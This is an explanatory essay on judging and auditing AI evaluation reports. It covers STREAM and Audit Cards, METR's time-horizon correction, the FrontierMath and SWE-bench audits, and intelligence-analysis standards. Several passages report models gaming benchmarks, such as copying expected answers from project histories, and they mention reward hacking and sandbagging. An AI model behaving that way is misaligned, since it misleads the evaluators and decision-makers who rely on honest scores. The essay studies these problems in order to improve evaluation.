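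An average score can also hide a serious omission. A report with full marks on everything except access and integrity would average 1.56, higher than any report in the sample. Readers should therefore look at the separate scores.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed but narrower standard. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but not human uplift studies or red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some of its authors work at METR and SecureBio, and it draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is mainly for the reports that developers publish with their models, but outside evaluators can use it too.

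STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the report must disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which results would show that the model has or lacks the capability; an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; who wrote the grading criteria and how they checked them. If people graded the answers: who they were, how they graded, and how far they agreed. If a model graded them: which model, how it graded, and whether anyone checked its grades against those of people or another model |
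| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards that were active and any attempts to bypass them; the prompts, tools and other elicitation methods |
| Model performance (3) | Suitable summary statistics; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance (5) | If people took the test for comparison: who they were, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. If nobody did: why not, and what else the reader can compare the score with |
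| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what evidence would have changed it; predictions about the near future; how long the team had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. A multiple-choice test doesn't need the criteria about graders, for instance.

Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. A report gets 0 points if it misses the minimum, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 1 if it also meets all or most of the further requirement. For example, if an evaluator writes that a model scored 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42 to 53%, the report gets 0.5 points for uncertainty. To get the full point, the evaluator also has to say how many times it ran the test.

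The criterion about which results would matter is especially useful to readers. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluator decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has it, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. Without this explanation, a reader might treat high and low scores as equally informative.

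Graders count only what is in the report. If a benchmark's designers published experts' scores in their own paper but the evaluator doesn't repeat them, the evaluator gets no credit for them. This strict rule suits readers who will never look up the other paper. The pass mark is also strict. McCaslin and colleagues think a report that doesn't fully satisfy every criterion gives outsiders too little information to scrutinise it, though they award half points to recognise partial efforts.

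### How three developers' reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applies STREAM, which the three researchers co-wrote, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers only developers' own reports, although several of the tests came from outside organisations such as SecureBio. The developers published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it.

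Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one of the three reports, 8 were at best partly met, and 7 were not met by any report. Individual tests scored lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

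The paper describes these results in most detail:

| What STREAM requires | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|
| An example question and answer | None of the three gave one |
| Full details of elicitation | None did, though many reports give basic information |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | None stated it concretely |
| Confidence intervals | On a virology test that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave them |
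| Human scores for comparison | On the same virology test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them and Google DeepMind did not |
| Changes to the usual version of a test | OpenAI explained them clearly for the protocol test but not for the virology test |

Some of these omissions affected what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that the model had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other papers, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison somewhat favored Gemini, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

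OpenAI's virology result shows how much the version of a test can matter. OpenAI reported results from a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio used its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have been expected to follow it, but a sentence on how the format might limit the scores would still have helped readers.

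The grading also involved judgement. For most tests, two authors graded independently, then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their grades to the companies and considered any objections. The procedure was careful, but they applied their own standard to only three reports, which were among the most detailed available at the time.

### Gradings from 2026

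No one appears to have published grades of 2026 reports using either Audit Cards or STREAM. The closest substitutes grade other things. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies, and it now ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a diverse range of external testers. A reader can't infer from this ranking that any particular tester's report is good.

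*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is much larger and mostly automatic. It introduces software that collects published benchmark results and checks which details are missing. In about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a prompt or a sampling setting.

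This study also matches developer and third-party reports on the same thing, which allows a better comparison between the two. In the matched reports, third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic details and developers 0.0%, so even the third parties left out most of what a reader would need. The figures cover settings, not matters such as payment, and a blank may sometimes mean that the database lacks a detail the original report included.

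Most readers also have nothing to check a score against. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

### A worked grading

One example is SecureBio's assessment of an OpenAI model before its release in 2026. The scores in the table cover only the passage that presents the main results, because a system card or news article is most likely to repeat that part. The report as a whole would score at least as high.

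| Feature | Evidence in the passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The virology test is "SecureBio's multimodal, static benchmark", so the evaluator has experience of designing such tests. There is nothing about the staff. | 1 |
| What | "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" identifies the version, and the passage names the tests. It does not say when the results will be out of date. | 1 |
| How | SecureBio uses "refusal-corrected performance" and compares the model with experts, who often "do not complete the entire evaluation". | 1 |
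| Access and resources | "Pre-Release" shows only that SecureBio had the model early. | 0 |
| Integrity | No statement on payment, contract or conflicts of interest. | 0 |
| Review and communication | No statement on who reviewed the work. | 0 |

Another grader could reasonably give the passage 2 points for "how", because it explains how SecureBio handled refusals and warns about the comparison with experts. It gets 1 in the table because it doesn't explain how well the tests represent real biological work.

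A reader would look in the rest of the report for specific statements that could raise the scores of zero. For access, either SecureBio's disclosure about the content filter for GPT-5.5 or its disclosure about the five business days for GPT-6 Astra would earn at least 1 point. For integrity, the reader would need to know whether OpenAI paid, who chose SecureBio, and whether OpenAI could change the text.

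Refusal rates can help a reader find a weakness in a report's evidence. SecureBio reports that on two of its tests, the new model beat every other model except Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Those two refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, and they ranked higher only when scored on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 90% of a test, that score comes from the remaining 10%, which may be easier than the rest. The ranking of the top three is therefore uncertain, and a reader can tell this only because SecureBio disclosed the refusals.

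In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the US government's CAISI prints the developer's claims next to its own findings. Z.ai claimed that on coding, the model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Seeing the two together helps readers notice that Z.ai's claim is about coding, while CAISI's finding is about capabilities in general. Anyone with enough computing power can also download the model and repeat the tests, so readers depend less on CAISI's word. They should still consider that an American agency is judging a competitor of American companies.

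### Why a good grade isn't enough

A test can be bad even if the evaluator discloses everything about it. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn readers not to use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They argue that full disclosure lets outside experts find a test's flaws. This is true, but readers without that expertise still have to wait for someone else to find them.

A sound test can also become uninformative within a year. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk had rapidly saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. An evaluator could describe one of these tests perfectly and fully meet nearly every criterion, but the result would still show very little about whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last.

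METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of good reporting on a measurement that largely failed, because METR gave a separate time horizon for each way of treating cheating. This allowed *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, to point out that nobody has set clear rules for what counts as cheating. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, readers would have understood the model less well.

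Poor reporting doesn't prove that a test was bad. An AISI report from 2024 averaged only 0.67 on Audit Cards, but the institute may have done excellent work and left out the details. A reader who can't repeat the test should still trust the result less, because without those details they can't tell whether the work was careful.

Different graders may give the same report different scores. To reduce this problem, McCaslin and colleagues asked five people to grade two recent reports with a near-final version of STREAM, then clarified its wording. Reed and colleagues still found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a scale of 0 to 2 loses a lot of detail. If one grader gave a point more than another on two of the nine components, their averages for the report would differ by 0.22, which is more than the difference between developers and third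 parties in Staufer and colleagues' sample.

Once evaluators know the criteria, they may write reports that meet them without telling readers much. STREAM tries to prevent this by asking for specific facts. A vague paragraph could satisfy a question such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?", so STREAM asks about the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers. These questions are harder to satisfy with vague answers, but an evaluator can still state something false. Graders also can't easily spot a missing disclosure that applies only in certain circumstances. For example, if an evaluator doesn't mention that it changed a test, the grader may not know there was a change to report.

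Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are hard to verify. They point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action, and they see Audit Cards as a first step towards this. Audit Cards are useful here because a specific claim is easier to investigate than an omission. For example, if an evaluator states that it received no payment, someone can check its accounts or ask the developer.

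Thorough reporting also takes time away from testing, which could be a serious problem for an evaluator with only a few days before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues respond that evaluators can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a template. Much of the information, such as staff expertise and funding, changes little between reports, so an evaluator could write it once and update it.

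### Redactions

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. A question about modifying a pathogen could help someone build a weapon, and a precise description of a jailbreak could help people use it. Publishing a whole private benchmark would risk contamination. But a developer might want to hide the same details because they are embarrassing, and readers can't tell why a detail is missing if the report simply leaves it out.

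STREAM allows evaluators to leave out sensitive information without losing points if they confirm in the report that they have shared it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute. That party must then provide a statement about the information, known as an attestation. For example, an institute could read the full elicitation methods and confirm that they follow best practice. Reed and colleagues suggest the same approach when developers consider those methods commercially valuable.

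Evaluators can often redact part of a detail and keep what the reader needs. STREAM's model answer includes a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps removed. The reader can still see that the model must produce a detailed protocol, that the question is about average in difficulty, and how long the hidden parts are. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one example carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole benchmark. Anthropic could have published a redacted example from its private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. Readers couldn't tell from its report whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

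The people who write an attestation need the relevant expertise and access to the unredacted material, and they should have no stake in the result. They should also say what they checked. "We have seen the redacted text" is much weaker than "we have seen the redacted text, and it supports the conclusion". Even with the stronger statement, readers have to trust a second organisation, but that organisation has less reason than the first to hide a bad result.

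### Questions for a ten-minute reading

Few readers have time to grade 28 criteria, but some shorter lists exist. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards, tells policymakers to ask who ran the test and whether anyone tested the relevant risks, since a missing result is not evidence of safety.

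With ten minutes, a reader could ask these questions in order:

1. **What is the main claim, and which model is it about?** Read the conclusion first and check that the version under test is the one that matters for the decision.
2. **Who did the work, who paid, and who could change the text?** If the report doesn't say, look on the evaluator's website. If the answer isn't there either, treat a reassuring conclusion with caution.
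3. **What access and how much time did the evaluators have?** A few days with public-level access can reveal a danger, but it can't do much to rule one out.
4. **How hard did they try, and did they read the transcripts?** Look for the harness, the token budget, and the treatment of refusals and cheating.
5. **What is the score compared with, and how uncertain is it?** A score of 60% means little until the reader knows how experts or earlier models did. Check that they took the same version of the test.
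6. **What result would have changed the conclusion?** If the evaluators would have reached the same conclusion whatever the score, the test contributed nothing to it.
7. **What is missing, and why?** Look for a reason for each redaction and the name of an outsider who has seen the full text.

A reader short of time should answer at least the first three questions. These require no technical knowledge, and the second and third cover the features on which reports scored worst.

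## How are errors in evaluations found and corrected?

A careful reader can notice that a report leaves something out, but not that an answer key is wrong or that the analysis code contains a mistake. To find those errors, someone has to go back to the tasks, the transcripts or the data. Each kind of check suits different errors:

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
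| Internal review by staff who did not run the test | Slips in the calculations; conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Assumptions that everyone in the organisation shares |
| Inspection of transcripts | Cheating, refusals, broken tools | Mistakes in the later analysis |
| Re-run by a second team | Bugs in one team's harness; chance results; undisclosed settings | Faults in tasks that both teams use |
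| Reanalysis of the data | Statistical mistakes; results that depend on one debatable choice | Faults in how the first team collected the data |
| Audit of the task set | Wrong answers, unfair or lenient scoring, contamination | Weak elicitation |

A public correction log lets people who relied on an old figure see that it has changed, though it doesn't catch errors. METR keeps one on its time-horizon page, with the date of each new model and correction.

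### METR's modelling mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

METR uses this formula for the probability that an AI model completes a task:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

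Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values of h and β that best fit the results. But its code also penalised large values of β (regularisation), which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so h came out too high.

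The mistake lowered 80% time horizons for all models. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope of the fitted logistic curve. It is a quarter of h when β is 1 and a sixteenth of h when β is 0.5.

METR's confidence intervals could not have revealed the mistake. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its results and refitting the curve, so every refit included the same penalty. The error was also small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

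When METR corrected the mistake, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had been public for 11 days and Claude Opus 4.5's for about ten weeks. In its account, METR doesn't say who found the mistake or how. METR had no obvious interest in finding it, since the correction made its best-known results less striking.

METR then looked for other choices in its analysis that might affect the results. These are some of the effects on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected time horizon was about 12 hours:

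| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | Falls by roughly 25 to 40%, with great uncertainty |

In the second result, the model's time horizon falls even though its score improves. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and without them it drops more steeply. None of these alternatives corrects an outright mistake, but each has a larger effect than METR's correction did. A figure can therefore still be imprecise after an evaluator has corrected an error in it.

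METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can also reanalyse its results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted four growth curves to the data. The curves matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. In the comments, METR researchers pointed out that the post had misdescribed how METR calculates its 80% time horizon, and the writer agreed. The reanalysis was limited because the data included an average human time for each task but not the individual times.

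### Epoch's revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Tiers 1 to 3 make up the main part, and Tier 4 is a smaller group of research-level problems. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

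On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check them. It released a second version a month later. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350 and about six times the earlier figure.

FrontierMath's main set had been complete since February 2025 and Tier 4 since June 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Faulty problems therefore stayed in use for more than 15 months in the main set and almost a year in Tier 4. Epoch had fixed a few errors earlier as they turned up, but this left most of them in place. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, it found faults in two problems and corrected the scores of five model versions, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath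 Tier 4*.

Epoch found the errors in its own benchmark, and the result is more credible because it was embarrassing for Epoch. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that the correction raised scores for all models and left the rankings broadly the same. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much of the mathematics each could do.

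### OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model has to fix each problem with code that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

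The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or faults in the benchmark. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

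OpenAI picked problems that models had failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems amount to about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. METR found a related problem in March 2026, when it reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

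OpenAI also looked for contamination after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI had interests on both sides, because it was admitting faults in a benchmark it had created but also sells models that the benchmark ranks.

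OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reported on an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked what the model was supposed to do. In one task, the tests were copied from buggy code, so a correct solution would fail.

Several companies then found problems of their own:

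- The data company Datacurve checked 30 random tasks in May 2026. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.
- Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.
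- Cursor, which makes coding software, examined the transcripts in June. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the answer in 63% of its successes, according to Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

By early July, OpenAI had done its own audit and withdrawn its recommendation, which had stood for more than four months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, while human reviews, with five engineers per task, found 249. The engineers were also more likely than the agents to find lenient tests, the fault that the LessWrong writer had reported in February.

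Some of the people who found these faults stood to gain from them. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, and Cursor has a competing model, though it disclosed a similar drop in its own model's score. OpenAI, by contrast, had to retract its advice. Self-interest is unlikely to explain the overall result, because people with such different interests all found serious faults.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks had no passable solution. Some of the broken tasks must therefore accept incorrect solutions, or models must be passing unfair tests through prior access to the expected answer. Adding points for broken tasks would not correct the old scores.

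### Several teams on one subject

A second team is most useful if it differs from the first in its methods, evidence or interests. The network of government institutes tried this in its first joint exercise in late 2024, when several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that even minor differences in method could affect the results. Because the model's weights were public, they could all test the same version, which is rarely possible with the leading closed models.

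In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Competitors have a reason to look hard for faults in each other's models, although one may hold back if the other is about to publish findings on its models. The two companies used different tests, so neither replicated the other's results.

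METR has checked a developer's reasoning instead of its scores. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report that assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. An internal Anthropic team and METR both reviewed the report. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. This kind of review can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, or that it holds for a different reason. It is less likely to reveal a bug in the original experiments.

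OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published separate reports on the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. OpenAI was investigating its own agents and had an interest in the outcome, so the two outside reports were an important check on its account. But nobody can re-run an incident, and outside investigators depend heavily on the records the company kept and was willing to share. If they agree with the company, this supports its interpretation of those records but can't show that the records are complete.

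### Why replication is hard

A second team often can't test the same model, because the developer has since changed or withdrawn it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of such a change. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to retire the finding automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

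Evaluators also have little time to check their work. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because it has to restart runs when its software breaks or tasks need fixing. An evaluator with only a few days before a launch, as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, can barely finish one set of tests, let alone have another team repeat them.

Some of the underlying measurements are also expensive to repeat. METR's task suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). To check those estimates, a second team would have to hire experts to do the tasks, and the experts might fail to finish some of them.

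If a second team re-runs an evaluation and gets a different score, it still has to work out why. The cause could be the harness, the settings, the provider or the hardware, and the first team may not have disclosed enough to tell. Even if the scores match, both could be wrong. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 on the benchmark and fixed some bugs in the testing software. This was good evidence that OpenAI had reported its scores accurately, but the re-run could not correct for the benchmark's broken tasks.

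### Private or public tasks

Public tasks are easier to check. The LessWrong writer could audit SWE-Bench Pro within a day because anyone could read the tasks. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors in the rest. But a public error can last a long time if nobody is responsible for fixing it. According to a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another LessWrong user audited all of SWE-Bench Pro, judged 15 to 24% of it unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers, but never got a reply.

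Private tasks protect better against contamination, but only if they stay private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to all the main set's problems and most of their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch withholds some solutions and some Tier 4 problems so that it can compare scores on shared and withheld material. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

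These comparisons give no clear sign that OpenAI's access helped its model. But they include so few problems that a modest advantage could easily go undetected, and Epoch made them before it corrected the benchmark.

Evaluators can also test whether public tasks distort a result by recalculating it without them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% time horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a drop of 40%. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks and thinks the model is just unusually good at that type of task. This is plausible, but readers have to rely partly on Anthropic's word.

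Evaluators can also publish information about private tasks without publishing the tasks. Because METR discloses how long its tasks take, *How to game the METR plot* could point out that only 14 of them fell between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models progressed during 2025. Outsiders can find this kind of weakness without seeing the tasks, but they can't find a wrong answer that way.

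In mathematics, evaluators can sometimes publish their problems without leaking the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 unsolved problems, for which models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. There is no answer key to leak, and anyone can verify a solution. But each problem must still be translated into Lean correctly. Epoch had AI translate 18 of them and warns that there may be errors.

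Evaluators in biology and cybersecurity usually have to keep their tasks private. They should then arrange an outside audit of them before relying on the scores, since the FrontierMath errors remained for over a year in a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted.

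## How do evaluation reports differ from other finished analytic products?

Readers who can't see an evaluator's private tasks have to rely on the finished document and the people who wrote it. Policymakers and investors have been in that position for decades, and the analysts and auditors who write for them have developed rules that evaluators could borrow. Some of these rules suit AI evaluations, but others depend on conditions that don't hold for AI models, such as the subject of a report staying much the same for a year.

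### What "finished" means

In intelligence work, a report is finished when analysts have turned raw information into judgements that policymakers can use. The CIA's *The Intelligence Cycle* describes a process that starts when policymakers ask for information. Officers gather it from sources such as foreign newspapers, agents and satellites, and specialists decrypt, translate and condense it. Analysts then consider how reliable, valid and relevant it is, fit together pieces that are often fragmentary or contradictory, and judge what they mean for the United States. The result may be a single page or a long study. Policymakers' decisions then raise new questions, and the cycle starts again.

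An intercepted phone call is therefore raw intelligence, while an assessment that a government will probably fall within a year is finished intelligence. In an AI evaluation, the transcripts and scores are the raw material. A report becomes a finished product when the evaluators explain what the results show about the model, how sure they are, and why the findings matter to someone's decision. By this definition, a leaderboard isn't a finished product, because readers have to do the analysis themselves.

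Finished intelligence informs decisions, but policymakers can dismiss an analyst's judgement, as a former senior intelligence officer stresses in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. Developers can likewise launch a model after a worrying evaluation, unless a law or contract prevents them.

### The standards of Directive 203

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its official text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the directive to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. George H. W. Bush issued the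 standards' forerunners in 1976, when he ran the CIA, according to CENTRA Technology's conference report *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020).

ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015. It has since made two technical amendments, neither of which changed the standards. The December 2022 amendment strengthened the role of the ombuds, an official to whom analysts can take concerns about bias or political pressure, and the 2023 amendment made agencies responsible for training analysts in the standards every year. The directive was still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list in April 2026, and a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists showed no replacement in July.

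The directive contains five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards:

| Tradecraft standard | What analysts should do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | State how likely something is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and why |
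| Evidence and judgement | Separate information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Address the reader's needs and the implications of the analysis |
| Argument | Put the main message first and support it with evidence and sound reasoning |
| Change | Explain how the judgement compares with earlier ones |
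| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements they can, including difficult ones |
| Visuals | Use charts, maps or images where they make the message clearer |

When analysts express a probability in words, they have to use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
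| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The likelihood of an event is separate from an analyst's confidence in that judgement, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst might consider a coup very unlikely but have low confidence in that view because it rests on a single source. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

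At the 2020 conference, the head of the National Intelligence Council said the directive states what qualities analysis should have, not how to do it. The directive is therefore easier to apply in another field than a technical guide such as NIST's draft on benchmark tests.

### The nine standards in an evaluation report

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turned the nine standards into a scorecard that rates AI systems from 0 to 3 on each standard. It treated the system as the analyst, so a program that summarised unclear material without offering alternative summaries would score badly on the standard for alternatives. The standards suit evaluation reports better than AI systems, because people write those reports to support decisions.

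The standard on **sources** needs little change. An evaluator's main sources are its own tests, so it should describe the tasks, harness and model version, along with their weaknesses. It should also say when evidence came from the developer. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. ODNI also encourages analysts to briefly summarise which sources matter most to the key judgements, which would be especially helpful to hurried readers of an evaluation.

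The standard on **uncertainty** also applies to evaluation reports. In the earlier worked example, 14 genuine passes on 46 tasks gave a score of 30%, with an interval of 19 to 45%. Using the directive's terms, the evaluator could write that the model is unlikely to complete a new task of this kind on its first attempt. A separate sentence could express moderate confidence, because there were only 46 tasks and reviewers may have missed some reward hacks. The evaluator must make clear that "unlikely" refers to completing the task, since the test did not measure how likely the model is to help someone cause harm.

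McMahon uses a report on a suspected spy to show how to separate evidence from judgement. The report should record that the suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, not just that he drove "evasively". Similarly, an evaluator should write that a model searched for the hidden tests and copied the expected answer before calling this cheating or scheming. Readers who disagree with the label can then still use the evidence.

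Considering **alternatives** is at least as important in evaluations as in intelligence. The evaluator should say which explanations for a low score, such as refusals or sandbagging, it checked and which remain open. ODNI considers this standard particularly important when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event could have serious effects. Tests for dangerous capabilities often meet both conditions.

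**Relevance** needs more adjustment. Intelligence analysts usually know which officials will read their work, while a single evaluation report may go to a developer, a regulator, an insurer and a hospital. The evaluator could explain the implications for each, or state which decision the test was meant to inform. Intelligence agencies avoid recommending policy, whereas Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include recommendations. A developer can use advice on how to fix a safeguard, but an evaluator that later tests a fix it recommended is partly judging its own advice.

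The standard on **argument** applies almost as written. If a report covers several judgements, its main message should draw on all of them. A list of twelve benchmark scores with no overall conclusion fails this standard, even if every score is correct.

To explain **change**, an evaluator has to work out whether a different result is due to the model, the harness or the tasks. An analyst who changes their mind about a foreign army can usually point to new information, but a higher score might only reflect a larger token budget. Meeting this standard takes extra work, such as re-estimating older models on a new task suite, as METR did.

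**Accuracy** is the hardest standard to transfer. ODNI does not want analysts to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. Evaluators can easily avoid such judgements by writing "we found no evidence that the model can do this", which remains true however dangerous the model turns out to be. The report would be more useful if the evaluator also said how likely the model is to have the ability, but readers may never find out whether that judgement was right.

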